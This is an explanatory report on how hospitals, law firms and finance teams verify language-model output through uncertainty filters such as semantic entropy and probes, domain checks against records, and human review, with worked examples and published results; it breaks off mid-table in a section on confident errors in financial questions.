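# Layered verification of AI output in medicine, law and finance: uncertainty filters, domain checks and human review

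## What layered verification is and how it is measured

Layered verification means running the output of a large language model through several different checks before anyone acts on it. A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and writes by predicting one word after another. Hospitals use these models to draft clinical notes, law firms use them for briefs, and finance departments use them for reports. A wrong statement in any of these documents can do real damage, and it usually reads as smoothly as a correct one.

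Layered verification usually has three layers. An uncertainty filter scores how doubtful an answer is, without consulting any outside authority on its subject. A domain check compares the answer with the records, rules or arithmetic of its field, such as a drug dictionary, a case-law database or the requirement that a balance sheet balance. People then review the answers that the automatic layers flag, or in some settings all of them. An output that goes into use without individual human review is an accepted output, and much of the subject concerns how many accepted outputs are wrong.

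The order of the layers is a design choice. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026), a paper on diagrams of how claims support or attack one another, proposes exact rule-based checks on every candidate, review by a second language model only in uncertain cases, and human review for cases the first two layers cannot decide.

### One discharge summary, from draft to signature

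A discharge summary tells a patient's next doctors what happened in hospital and what should happen now. Suppose a model drafts one for a patient with pneumonia. The draft contains three statements: the patient should take an antibiotic for five more days, the hospital has booked a cardiology appointment, and the patient has a moderately narrowed heart valve.

The uncertainty filter comes first. One common type has the model write the answer several times and measures how much the versions differ in meaning. If some versions list five days of antibiotics and others list seven, that sentence gets a high doubt score. The cardiology appointment appears in every version, so it passes even if nobody booked it.

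The domain check then compares the summary with the patient's record. Doses, dates and identifiers can be matched exactly, such as whether the prescription runs for five more days. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) keeps exact rules for such values, because comparing them only by similarity of meaning would lose that certainty. Free text needs a looser method. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a second model grades each summary sentence against the record five times and averages the grades. The software puts red flags on summary sentences that probably lack support, and blue flags on sentences in the record that look important and are missing from the summary. Here the record contains no booking, so the cardiology sentence gets a red flag.

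Last, a clinician reads the draft with its flags, corrects it against the chart and signs it. The signature is compulsory at US hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, whose standard, as *AgenticSum* (2026) explains, requires the responsible practitioner to authenticate every discharge summary. So a discharge summary as a whole never becomes an accepted output, but its unflagged sentences can come close to being accepted outputs if a hurried clinician looks only at the flagged ones. The signed summary then goes to the family doctor, who will probably trust it.

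### Why the errors read so well

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace hallucinations to two stages of a model's development. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word. Spelling and grammar recur constantly in the training text, so the model learns them almost perfectly. A private person's birthday follows no pattern. If the text contains it once or never, the model can still write a well-formed sentence giving a date, but the date will be a plausible guess. In a simplified setting, they prove that the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong, even if the training text has no mistakes.

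Later training could correct this by teaching the model to answer "I don't know", but most tests mark that answer as wrong. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more answers right than GPT-5-mini by answering almost everything. Its error rate was above three quarters, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. Developers who choose models by accuracy will tend to choose the one that guesses more.

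Well-written AI output is not necessarily true. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that LLMs state medical falsehoods in the same confident tone as correct content, which makes the falsehoods hard to spot in a busy clinic.

### Four kinds of error

The birthday argument applies best to invented facts. A model that summarizes a chart has the facts in its input and can also fail in other ways.

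**Invented facts**, usually called hallucinations, have no basis in the source. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), Williams, Bains and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize 100 emergency visits. Artsi and colleagues report that 42% of the summaries contained hallucinations. These included specialist follow-ups that nobody had arranged and a headache that the model filled in where the original text was blacked out.

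**Misread sources** are errors in which the output misstates a fact that is in the record. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from ten physicians on a GPT-4 summarizer inside the Epic record system. One physician noticed that the summary described a patient's aortic valve narrowing as "moderate" when the cardiology note had recorded it as "severe", a difference that could change treatment.

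**Wrong reasoning** draws a bad conclusion from correct facts. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026), Zhu, Pan and colleagues had two models from November 2025 write ward-round records for 256 poisoning patients. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rated the severity of several poisonings one point too high, and GPT-5.1 listed a correct diagnosis among the alternatives when it should have come first. Such errors are hard to catch by comparing the output with the patient's record. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) notes that discharge summaries mix summary with clinical inference and planning, and a newly written plan has no chart entry to check it against.

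**Omissions** leave out something the reader needed. One summary in the Epic trial did not mention that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although a source note did. In their comments on 147 summaries, physicians noted missing information 46 times and hallucinations 5 times. Information was missing partly because the tool could take in so little text that it sometimes covered only two notes. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) explains that omissions are also harder to detect because there is no fixed list of claims to verify. The checker has to go through the whole chart, decide what matters, and then look for it in the summary.

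Published studies classify these errors differently. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) counts negations, which are statements that contradict the consultation, as hallucinations, while this report would class them as misreadings. The models in most of these studies are well behind those of late 2026, so the results are better evidence of which errors occur than of how often they occur now.

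### Why one check is not enough

The case for layers starts from the fact that some errors do much more harm than others. Most are minor, and a checking system is useful mainly for catching the few that are serious. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, inventing what an acronym stands for matters less than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. In the GPT-4 notes that Asgari and colleagues examined, clinicians judged 44% of hallucinated sentences to be major, meaning that they could change diagnosis or management, against 16.7% of omissions. Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference in average harm scores between models and physicians, but records with high potential for harm made up 2% of GPT-5.1's output and 3.1% of DeepSeek's, against 0.8% of the physicians'.

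Reviewing everything also takes a lot of time. Clinicians in the *CARE* study took about 11 minutes per document, so 10,000 documents would take about 1,830 hours.

Every check misses some errors. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (2026) notes that a filter that relies on repeated answers can be overconfident when the model makes the same mistake each time. Exact rules cover only the problems someone wrote a rule for. A second model can check for a wider range of problems but is less reliable. In the argument-graph study, the reviewing model caught nearly all structural defects, but it also objected to one in ten correct graphs and changed its verdict on identical input. Human reviewers miss errors too. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a draft that mentioned a splint nobody had applied. Five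 of six physicians removed the mention, and the least experienced left it in.

Adding a second check helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. Suppose a filter lets 40 errors through. If the second layer catches half of all errors, regardless of whether the filter would catch them, about 20 remain. If both layers miss the same kinds of errors, all 40 may remain.

### Measuring a layer

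Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are wrong. This 2% error rate is hypothetical but plausible. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that clinicians at a Dutch hospital rejected 3.1% of 292 model-written summaries in April 2025. Suppose also that a filter flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
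| Flagged for a person | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Accepted | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Four measures come straight from the table:

- The **catch rate** is the fraction of wrong outputs that the layer flags: 160 of 200, or 80%. Technical papers call it recall or sensitivity.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the fraction of right outputs that it flags: 980 of 9,800, or 10%.
- The **review share** is the fraction of all outputs that go to a person: 1,140 of 10,000, or 11.4%.
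- The **accepted-error rate** is the fraction of accepted outputs that are wrong: 40 of 8,860, or 0.45%.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off using the standard terms, coverage and risk. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles by itself, here 88.6%, and risk is the error rate within that share.

The filter cut the share of outputs that people review from 100% to 11.4%. The error rate among the unreviewed outputs is below 0.5%, compared with the original 2%. The remaining reviews take about 209 hours at 11 minutes each.

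The reviewers may be less impressed, since only 160 of their 1,140 cases, or 14%, contain an error. This follows from the rarity of errors and needs no defect in the filter. There are 49 right outputs for every wrong one, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces a large pile of false alarms. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are true = *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

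With the same filter, two in three flags would be real errors if the error rate were 20%, but fewer than one in sixty would be if it were 0.2%. As models improve, reviewers therefore see a larger share of false alarms unless the filter improves too. A yield of 14% is still decent, because 1,140 outputs picked at random would contain only about 23 errors.

Real systems show the same effect. The error rates, catch rates and flagged shares that Bedi and colleagues publish for summaries by Llama-3.3-70B imply that only 22% to 49% of hallucination flags were correct, depending on the task, with about 36% correct for discharge summaries. By the same calculation, about 84% of omission flags on discharge summaries were correct, because another model, GPT-5, had labelled 61% of the sentences in the record as important and missing. But those flags covered two thirds of the record, so they would save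 reviewers little work.

A filter usually produces a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which an output counts as doubtful. **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the score across all possible cut-offs. It is the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher doubt score than a random right one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the filter in the example could only sort outputs into flagged and unflagged, its AUROC would be 0.85, counting ties as half. It would be 0.85 with either 200 or 2,000 wrong outputs, so a filter with a good AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. AUROC also averages over cut-offs that nobody would use. Lin and colleagues therefore report both AUROC and how many of a record's important sentences rank in the top 100, since their system examines only those.

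Error rates also depend on the unit counted, so a rate "per output" means little unless the reader knows whether an output is a sentence or a document. The GPT-4 notes in the study by Asgari and colleagues averaged about 29 sentences. If 2% of sentences were wrong and the errors fell independently, about 44% of such notes would contain at least one error.

All these measures also require knowing which outputs are wrong. Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, built an automatic gate that accepts clinical notes, returns them for revision or escalates them to a larger model. When they ran the reference notes from their synthetic test data through the gate, it accepted only 32.4%, largely because the notes fell short of its standard for completeness. Acceptance by such a gate shows that a note meets the gate's rubric, but separate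 evidence is needed to show that the note is clinically correct.

The figures also don't measure how serious the 40 remaining errors are. If 20 of the original 200 errors could badly hurt someone, the filter could flag 160 harmless errors, miss all 20 dangerous ones, and still have a catch rate of 80% and an accepted-error rate of 0.45%. Detecting this problem requires a separate catch rate for serious errors, which takes many more labelled cases to estimate because serious errors are even rarer.

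## How uncertainty filters score an answer

The filter in the example above caught 80% of wrong outputs and flagged 10% of right ones. How close a real filter comes to those rates depends mostly on its doubt score. To get a score, software can read the probabilities the model assigned to its words, ask the model how sure it is, compare repeated answers, or examine the model's internal activity. Developers can also train the model to decline to answer. Some of these methods add almost nothing to the cost of an answer, and others multiply it by ten. Several need access that the vendors of the strongest models don't give.

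| Signal | What it needs from the model | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probability of each token written | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few more words of output |
| P(True) | Probability of one token, or repeated yes/no replies | One short question, plus any sampled alternatives |
| Agreement | Text only | Several more answers |
| Semantic entropy | Text only; token probabilities are optional | About ten more answers, plus comparisons of meaning |
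| Probe | Internal activations | A very small calculation, after training on labelled answers |
| Trained abstention | Permission to retrain the model | None after training |

### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each one, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and software usually works with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

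log P(answer) = Σ log P(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens)

Every extra token lowers this sum, so a long answer looks more doubtful than a short one even if it is just as likely to be true. The usual fix is to divide the sum by the number of tokens. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this correction but notes that it has little theoretical justification.

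Averaging can hide a single uncertain token. Suppose a ten-token sentence contains nine tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one, the dose, with a probability of 0.3. The geometric average is 0.88, which looks reassuring even though the only token that matters was close to a guess. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a comparison on models that take images as well as text, found evidence consistent with this when it measured the entropy at each token. Entropy describes how widely probability is spread over the options. It is zero if one option has all the probability and highest if all options are equally likely. The highest single-token entropy in an answer predicted errors better than the average entropy did.

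An answer can also have a low probability because there are other ways to word it. "Stop after five days" and "five more days, then stop" give the same instruction, but the probability is split between them. Claim-conditioned probability is one way to correct for this. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as isolating factual uncertainty by comparing the meanings of the candidate tokens at each step.

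Models that write out long reasoning before they answer make the signal even noisier, because most of the tokens belong to the reasoning. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) runs a second model over the same reasoning and counts the tokens where the two models' predictions strongly disagree. Its confidence scores had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy) of 13.0%, compared with 32.7% to 42.4% for standard methods that use the whole sequence.

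### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest way to measure uncertainty is to ask the model to add a confidence figure, such as "90%", to its answer, which requires no special access. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tests only prompt-based methods like this one for models that work through many steps, because the alternatives need repeated runs, retraining or data that most commercial services withhold.

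The confidence figure is often nearly useless. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 80.7% of the readable confidence figures were at the maximum, whether the answer was right or wrong, and 9.6% of responses contained no readable figure. The average AUROC was only 0.60. A cut-off also can't separate tied answers, so if four fifths of answers carry the maximum score, any cut-off that accepts some answers must accept all of those.

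**P(True)** scores an answer by asking the model whether it is true and measuring the probability the model assigns to the token for "true". In the version that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the prompt lists several sampled answers, then gives the main answer and asks whether it is (a) true or (b) false, and the score is the probability of "a". They included up to 20 solved examples in the prompt, so this version needs some labelled data. For GPT-4, which did not then provide probabilities, they asked a yes/no version of the question ten times and used the share of "yes" answers as the score.

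In the image-and-text comparison, reading the model's probability of "true" instead of its written confidence figure raised average AUROC from 0.60 to 0.71. The reason may be that the written figure loses differences in probability, since a model can write "100%" both when the probability of "true" is 0.97 and when it is 0.6.

### From agreement to semantic entropy

A filter that compares repeated answers, like the one in the discharge summary example, needs a measure of agreement. The simplest is the share of answers that match the most common one. This works well for a multiple-choice letter or a date, where software can compare answers exactly. For free text, the filter also needs a way to determine whether two differently worded sentences agree.

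Semantic entropy supplies one, and it also takes account of how the dissenting answers are distributed. The method of Farquhar and colleagues has three steps:

1. **Sample.** The model answers the same question several times, with only the random seed changing. They used ten answers at temperature 1, a setting that allows plenty of variation. They also drew one answer at temperature 0.1, which is close to the model's most likely answer, and it was this answer whose correctness they tried to predict.
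2. **Group.** Software takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. An answer joins a group if the two entail each other, meaning that if either is true the other must be. Otherwise it starts a new group.
3. **Compute the entropy.** If group *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the score is

SE = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other. "Take the antibiotic with food for five more days" entails "take the antibiotic for five more days", but the second doesn't entail the first, so they belong in separate groups. A language model checks for entailment using the question as context, so "Paris" can match "the capital of France is Paris".

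The standard version calculates *pᵢ* by adding the probabilities of the answers in each group, then rescaling the totals so that they sum to 1. The discrete version uses the share of answers in each group, so it needs only the text of the answers. The two performed about equally well.

Take the patient with pneumonia again, and suppose a model answers 15 times how much longer the antibiotic should continue. Ten answers mean five days, three mean seven days and two mean ten days. The discrete version gives group probabilities of 0.667, 0.200 and 0.133. With base-10 logarithms,

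SE = −(0.667 log 0.667 + 0.200 log 0.200 + 0.133 log 0.133) ≈ 0.117 + 0.140 + 0.117 ≈ 0.37.

The filter rejects this question and sends it to a person if the cut-off is 0.3, but accepts it if the cut-off is 0.6. Choosing between them requires labelled data and a decision about how many errors to tolerate. The score also depends on the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms the same answers score 0.86, which is above both cut-offs, so a published cut-off can't be used without knowing its base. The maximum score depends on the number of answers. In base 10, ten answers that all differ score 1, and 15 score 1.18.

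Simple agreement would be 10 out of 15 here, whatever the other five answers were. Semantic entropy also depends on how much those five agree with each other. It would be 0.28 if all five said seven days, just low enough to pass the stricter cut-off, and 0.51 if each gave a different length.

The score applies to the question as a whole, so if the hospital's software delivered one of the two "ten days" answers, the score would still be 0.37. Fifteen identical answers score zero even if all of them are wrong, which is how confidently wrong answers pass the filter.

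### What the 2024 experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and elementary mathematics problems. They put 400 test questions from each set to six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 marked the answers against reference answers, after the researchers had checked its marking against human judgements.

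Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy computed from token sequences without grouping, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states. The AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

The method targets confabulations, meaning wrong answers that change with the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. The method does not target errors that a model repeats every time. The tests counted both kinds of error, so an AUROC of 0.79 suggests that a large share of the tested models' mistakes were confabulations.

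The grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes gave "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

These results come from six models that are all far weaker than current ones. The researchers also withheld the passages that contained the answers, because the models made too few errors to study when given the passages. A hospital model summarizing a chart, however, is given the chart. The experiments therefore support semantic entropy as a test for missing knowledge, but they provide less evidence about how well it detects a misread record.

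### Better grouping and cheaper scores

Later work has mostly kept the approach and changed its components. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, point out that grouping answers one at a time makes the result depend on their order. Suppose answer A matches B, and B matches C, but the entailment model rejects A and C as a pair. All three are grouped together if B comes first, but C ends up alone if A does. Li and Du instead give each answer partial membership in several groups, using graded similarity scores in place of yes/no judgements.

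Kernel language entropy also uses graded similarities. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, it had the best AUROC for 11 of 12 models, using ten samples per question. Its AUROC was 0.04 to 0.09 higher than that of the best token-level method. P(True) came second and matched it at the largest model size. In the 2024 experiments, too, P(True) seemed to improve as models grew. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), a study of models that take audio, found that semantic entropy and P(True) generally beat token-level entropy, although the ranking was less stable on tests of trustworthiness. Comparing meanings has therefore kept its advantage on newer and different kinds of models, but it may lose that advantage as models get better at judging their own answers.

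The main objection to these methods is the amount of computation they need. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), semantic entropy requires about ten full answers per question, plus entailment checks that can grow with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers require up to 90 checks if they all differ and 18 if they all agree.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. Developers collect answers from the model, label them right or wrong, and train the classifier on them. Running the trained probe takes almost no computation. A probe can also learn to predict semantic entropy from a single pass, and software can produce the training labels for this without anyone marking answers.

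Probes learn from particular questions and may do worse on others. The internal-state classifier in the 2024 experiments was a simple probe, and it performed worse when its training and test questions came from different sets. A probe that a hospital fits on cardiology notes may therefore not work on psychiatry notes.

On familiar kinds of questions, newer probes can match semantic entropy. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. In one comparison, when both filters accepted the same share of questions, the error rate among accepted answers averaged 31.5% with the probe and 31.3% with semantic entropy.

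### Scoring long answers claim by claim

Comparing meanings works best on a sentence that makes one statement. Two accurate versions of a discharge summary might present different facts in a different order, so comparing them whole would mostly measure differences in selection and layout. Farquhar and colleagues found with biographies that rewriting one sentence at a time doesn't solve this, because the model might write about family in one version of a sentence and about profession in the next.

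Their solution was to turn each claim back into questions:

1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three more times, as briefly as possible.
4. Software computes the semantic entropy of those three answers together with the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the doubt score of the claim.

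For the cardiology appointment in the discharge summary, one question might be "Which follow-up has the hospital arranged?" If one new answer is a chest X-ray, another is a visit to the family doctor and a third is that there is no follow-up, the claim gets a high uncertainty score.

They tried this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, and 45 were wrong. Semantic entropy ranked the claims substantially better than P(True), and better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. If the filter removed more than about 20% of the claims, however, P(True) left slightly more accurate text. Most of the procedure's errors came from the second step, because the generated questions sometimes didn't address the main point of the claim.

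Six questions with three answers each make 18 extra answers per claim. At one claim per sentence, a clinical note of about 29 sentences, the average for the GPT-4 notes described earlier, would need over 500 short answers. That is affordable for some documents with a cheap model, but it explains the interest in single-pass methods. Scoring each claim separately can help the reviewer find the doubtful sentence instead of having to doubt the whole page.

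### Training a model to abstain

The filters described so far don't change the model. Developers can instead train it to answer "I don't know", which reverses the incentive that makes models guess. An early method, R-Tuning, finds training questions that the model can't answer and teaches it to decline them. A newer one, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore loses 0.4 points on average, and answering scores better than abstaining only if the chance is above 50%.

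Error rate alone can make a model that answers only some questions look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first has a lower error rate, but the second might do as well if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. The researchers therefore compared methods at the same share of questions answered.

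They also separated two ways to reduce errors. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong and withholds 20 answers, of which 17 were wrong. Then 13 errors remain among 80 answers, an accepted-error rate of 16%. If training also corrects four answers, nine errors remain and the rate is 11%. The general formula is

accepted-error rate = (original errors − net corrections − withheld errors) / answers given.

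TruthRL's advantage came mainly from correcting wrong answers. It was no better at choosing which questions to decline than a semantic entropy filter on the untrained model. The untrained model would have got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong, compared with 84.6% of those declined by the semantic entropy filter and 59.5% of those declined by a filter using average token probabilities.

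That suggests training the model only for accuracy and letting a filter decide when to abstain. With a probe as the filter, this combination had an accepted-error rate 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's on average and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The lead is modest, but the filter's operator can also move its cut-off. A model trained to abstain has one built-in answer rate, which is hard to change even with retraining. In theory, raising the score for an abstention from −0.5 to +0.5 should raise the chance of being right above which answering scores better than abstaining from 25% to 75%. But in eight of nine settings, the share of questions TruthRL answered varied by less than five percentage points across versions trained with different abstention scores.

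Training a model to be more accurate can make its uncertainty filter worse. The training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every setting, but on Llama-3.1-8B the AUROC of token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy often fell substantially. Probes refitted to the new model held up better. An organization that updates its model should therefore retest its filter, even if the new model is more accurate.

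Training can also improve the confidence figure itself, but the result depends on what developers reward. A model that states 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its figures can't separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model instead states 20% for every right answer and 10% for every wrong one, it is badly calibrated, but a filter could use its figures to separate the two perfectly.

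Luo and colleagues compared three rewards on this point. The first gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ignores confidence. The second subtracts (*s* − *y*)², where *s* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so it encourages calibration. Their own reward, RLSR, ranks a batch of *N* answers from least to most confident. The answer at rank *r* earns or loses

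*w* = 1/*N* + 1/(*N* − 1) + … + 1/(*N* − *r* + 1).

In a batch of four, the weights from the least to the most confident answer are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08. An error in the most confident answer therefore carries over eight times the penalty of an error in the least confident one.

On questions that require combining several facts, Qwen2.5-7B trained with RLSR got 66.0% of its most confident tenth of answers right, compared with 53.5% with the calibration reward and 45.5% with the plain reward. The calibration reward produced much better calibrated confidence figures than RLSR, but they were less useful for filtering answers. On questions that all three versions got right or all three got wrong, average confidence under RLSR was 0.89 for right answers and 0.52 for wrong ones, compared with 1.00 and 0.98 under the plain reward.

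The gain was smaller in medicine. Luo and colleagues tested the same models on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and aimed for 75% accuracy on the accepted answers. The models answered 57% to 59% of all the questions correctly. RLSR met the target with 78.9% accuracy but accepted only 3.0% of the 1,273 test questions, or about 38. The version trained for calibration accepted about 18 and got 13 right, which missed the target. These are too few answers to compare the two methods reliably. The results do show that a filter can't make up for a weak model, because people would still have had to answer 97% of the questions.

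### What closed models reveal

Hospitals, law firms and banks often use a commercial model through an API, an interface that sends a request to the vendor's servers and returns the output. This access rules out many of the methods in the table. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a benchmark of models that operate software through its screen, included 13 methods that use token probabilities or internal states. None of these could run on the three leading closed models it tested. No leading vendor exposes internal states, and Anthropic has never exposed token probabilities.

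OpenAI and Google used to offer wider access to log probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, doesn't support them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for log probabilities whenever a GPT-6 model reasons before answering. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason first, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning switched off. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why the probabilities had disappeared. The reply was that this was intended and that Gemini 3.X models no longer return them.

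Methods that use only text still work, though they have become less convenient: stated confidence, agreement, discrete semantic entropy, and P(True) estimated from repeated yes/no replies. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, and neither does Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*. Repeated answers therefore vary only as much as the default setting allows, and a cut-off chosen at another temperature may no longer fit. Each repeat may also involve a full round of reasoning.

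A separate scoring model can avoid both problems. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained one on answers from seven language models to predict whether an answer is correct. It needs only one pass and no access to the internals of the model that wrote the answer. Its AUROC was 0.862 on new answers from the same seven models, and it also transferred to thirteen models not used in training. The 0.862 isn't directly comparable with the 0.790 for semantic entropy in 2024, since the models and questions differ. Like a probe, the scorer was trained on labelled answers, so a hospital or law firm would need to test it on its own documents before relying on it.

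## Errors that uncertainty filters let through

Most uncertainty filters measure how much a model's answers vary or how widely it spreads probability across possible answers. They don't measure whether an answer is correct, so a wrong answer that the model repeats every time passes the filter. Farquhar and colleagues write that semantic entropy "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". Their examples include misconceptions learned from the training data and systematic failures of reasoning.

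*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, whose questions people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. It distinguished between them with an AUROC of only 0.58, while probes reached 0.77 to 0.92.

Outdated knowledge causes a similar problem. A model may well repeat an old rule every time, because the rule was once correct and probably appears in many documents. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on current Australian clinical policy. In July 2026, ten models gave 153 wrong answers that the researchers could classify. Of these, 66% gave a superseded Australian rule, 22% gave another country's rule, and 12% matched no rule. Two identical runs of one model agreed in 276 of 284 cases, so repeating the questions would have exposed few errors.

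Other errors come from what the model reads. Suppose the chart of the pneumonia patient lists the wrong dose of a heart drug. Every version of the discharge summary will probably copy that dose, so the semantic entropy will be zero. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a filter that scores each claim in a summary can't score a missing claim. The Epic summarizer described earlier sometimes covered only two notes, and sampling it ten times would have produced ten summaries of the same two notes.

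### Mistakes that a model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) distinguished errors that vary across repeated samples from errors that stay the same. They called a model's wrong main answer a self-consistent error if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as it. On four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones.

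An AUROC below 0.5 means the wrong answers looked less doubtful than the right ones. The test design partly explains this, since it selected wrong answers that never varied and compared them with right answers that sometimes did. But signals that don't rely on resampling also got worse. P(True) scored 0.53 to 0.75 on the self-consistent errors, and token probabilities scored 0.46 to 0.63. Probes did best, at 0.75 to 0.86, when their training and test questions came from the same set.

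Larger models don't necessarily make fewer of these errors. Across nine models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied across repeated answers became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar pattern with GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the model's 50 answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave less consistent answers and was about as accurate overall. Some of the GPQA answer keys may be wrong, so the true error rate could be somewhat lower.

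When a model reasons before answering, it makes fewer errors, but its wrong answers are more likely to match, which makes them harder to catch with a filter that compares answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made it more likely that two wrong answers to the same question would match. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average.

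A model can be confidently wrong even about something it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered correctly in six out of six attempts and asked them again after a short introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project. The model now got some of them wrong. Between 10% and 40% of these wrong answers were above the certainty cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones, whether the researchers measured certainty by token probabilities or by semantic entropy.

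These errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. With Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, the confidently wrong answers under two different introductions overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for random selections of its errors. Asking a question in a different context can therefore expose some errors that resampling the same prompt misses, but others will survive the change. The experiment used open models of up to 27 billion parameters and prompts chosen to provoke mistakes, so the 10% to 40% range is not an estimate of how common these errors are in ordinary use.

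### Confident errors in financial questions

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured how many confident errors occur in financial questions and whether a probe can find them. Some questions came from FinQA and required calculating figures, such as a growth rate, from filings by S&P 500 companies. The others came from TAT-QA and were simpler questions about tables in annual reports. An answer counted as confident if eight resampled answers all matched it. The probe used activations from a layer two thirds of the way through the model.

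The table shows the results on roughly 6,100 FinQA questions per model.

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
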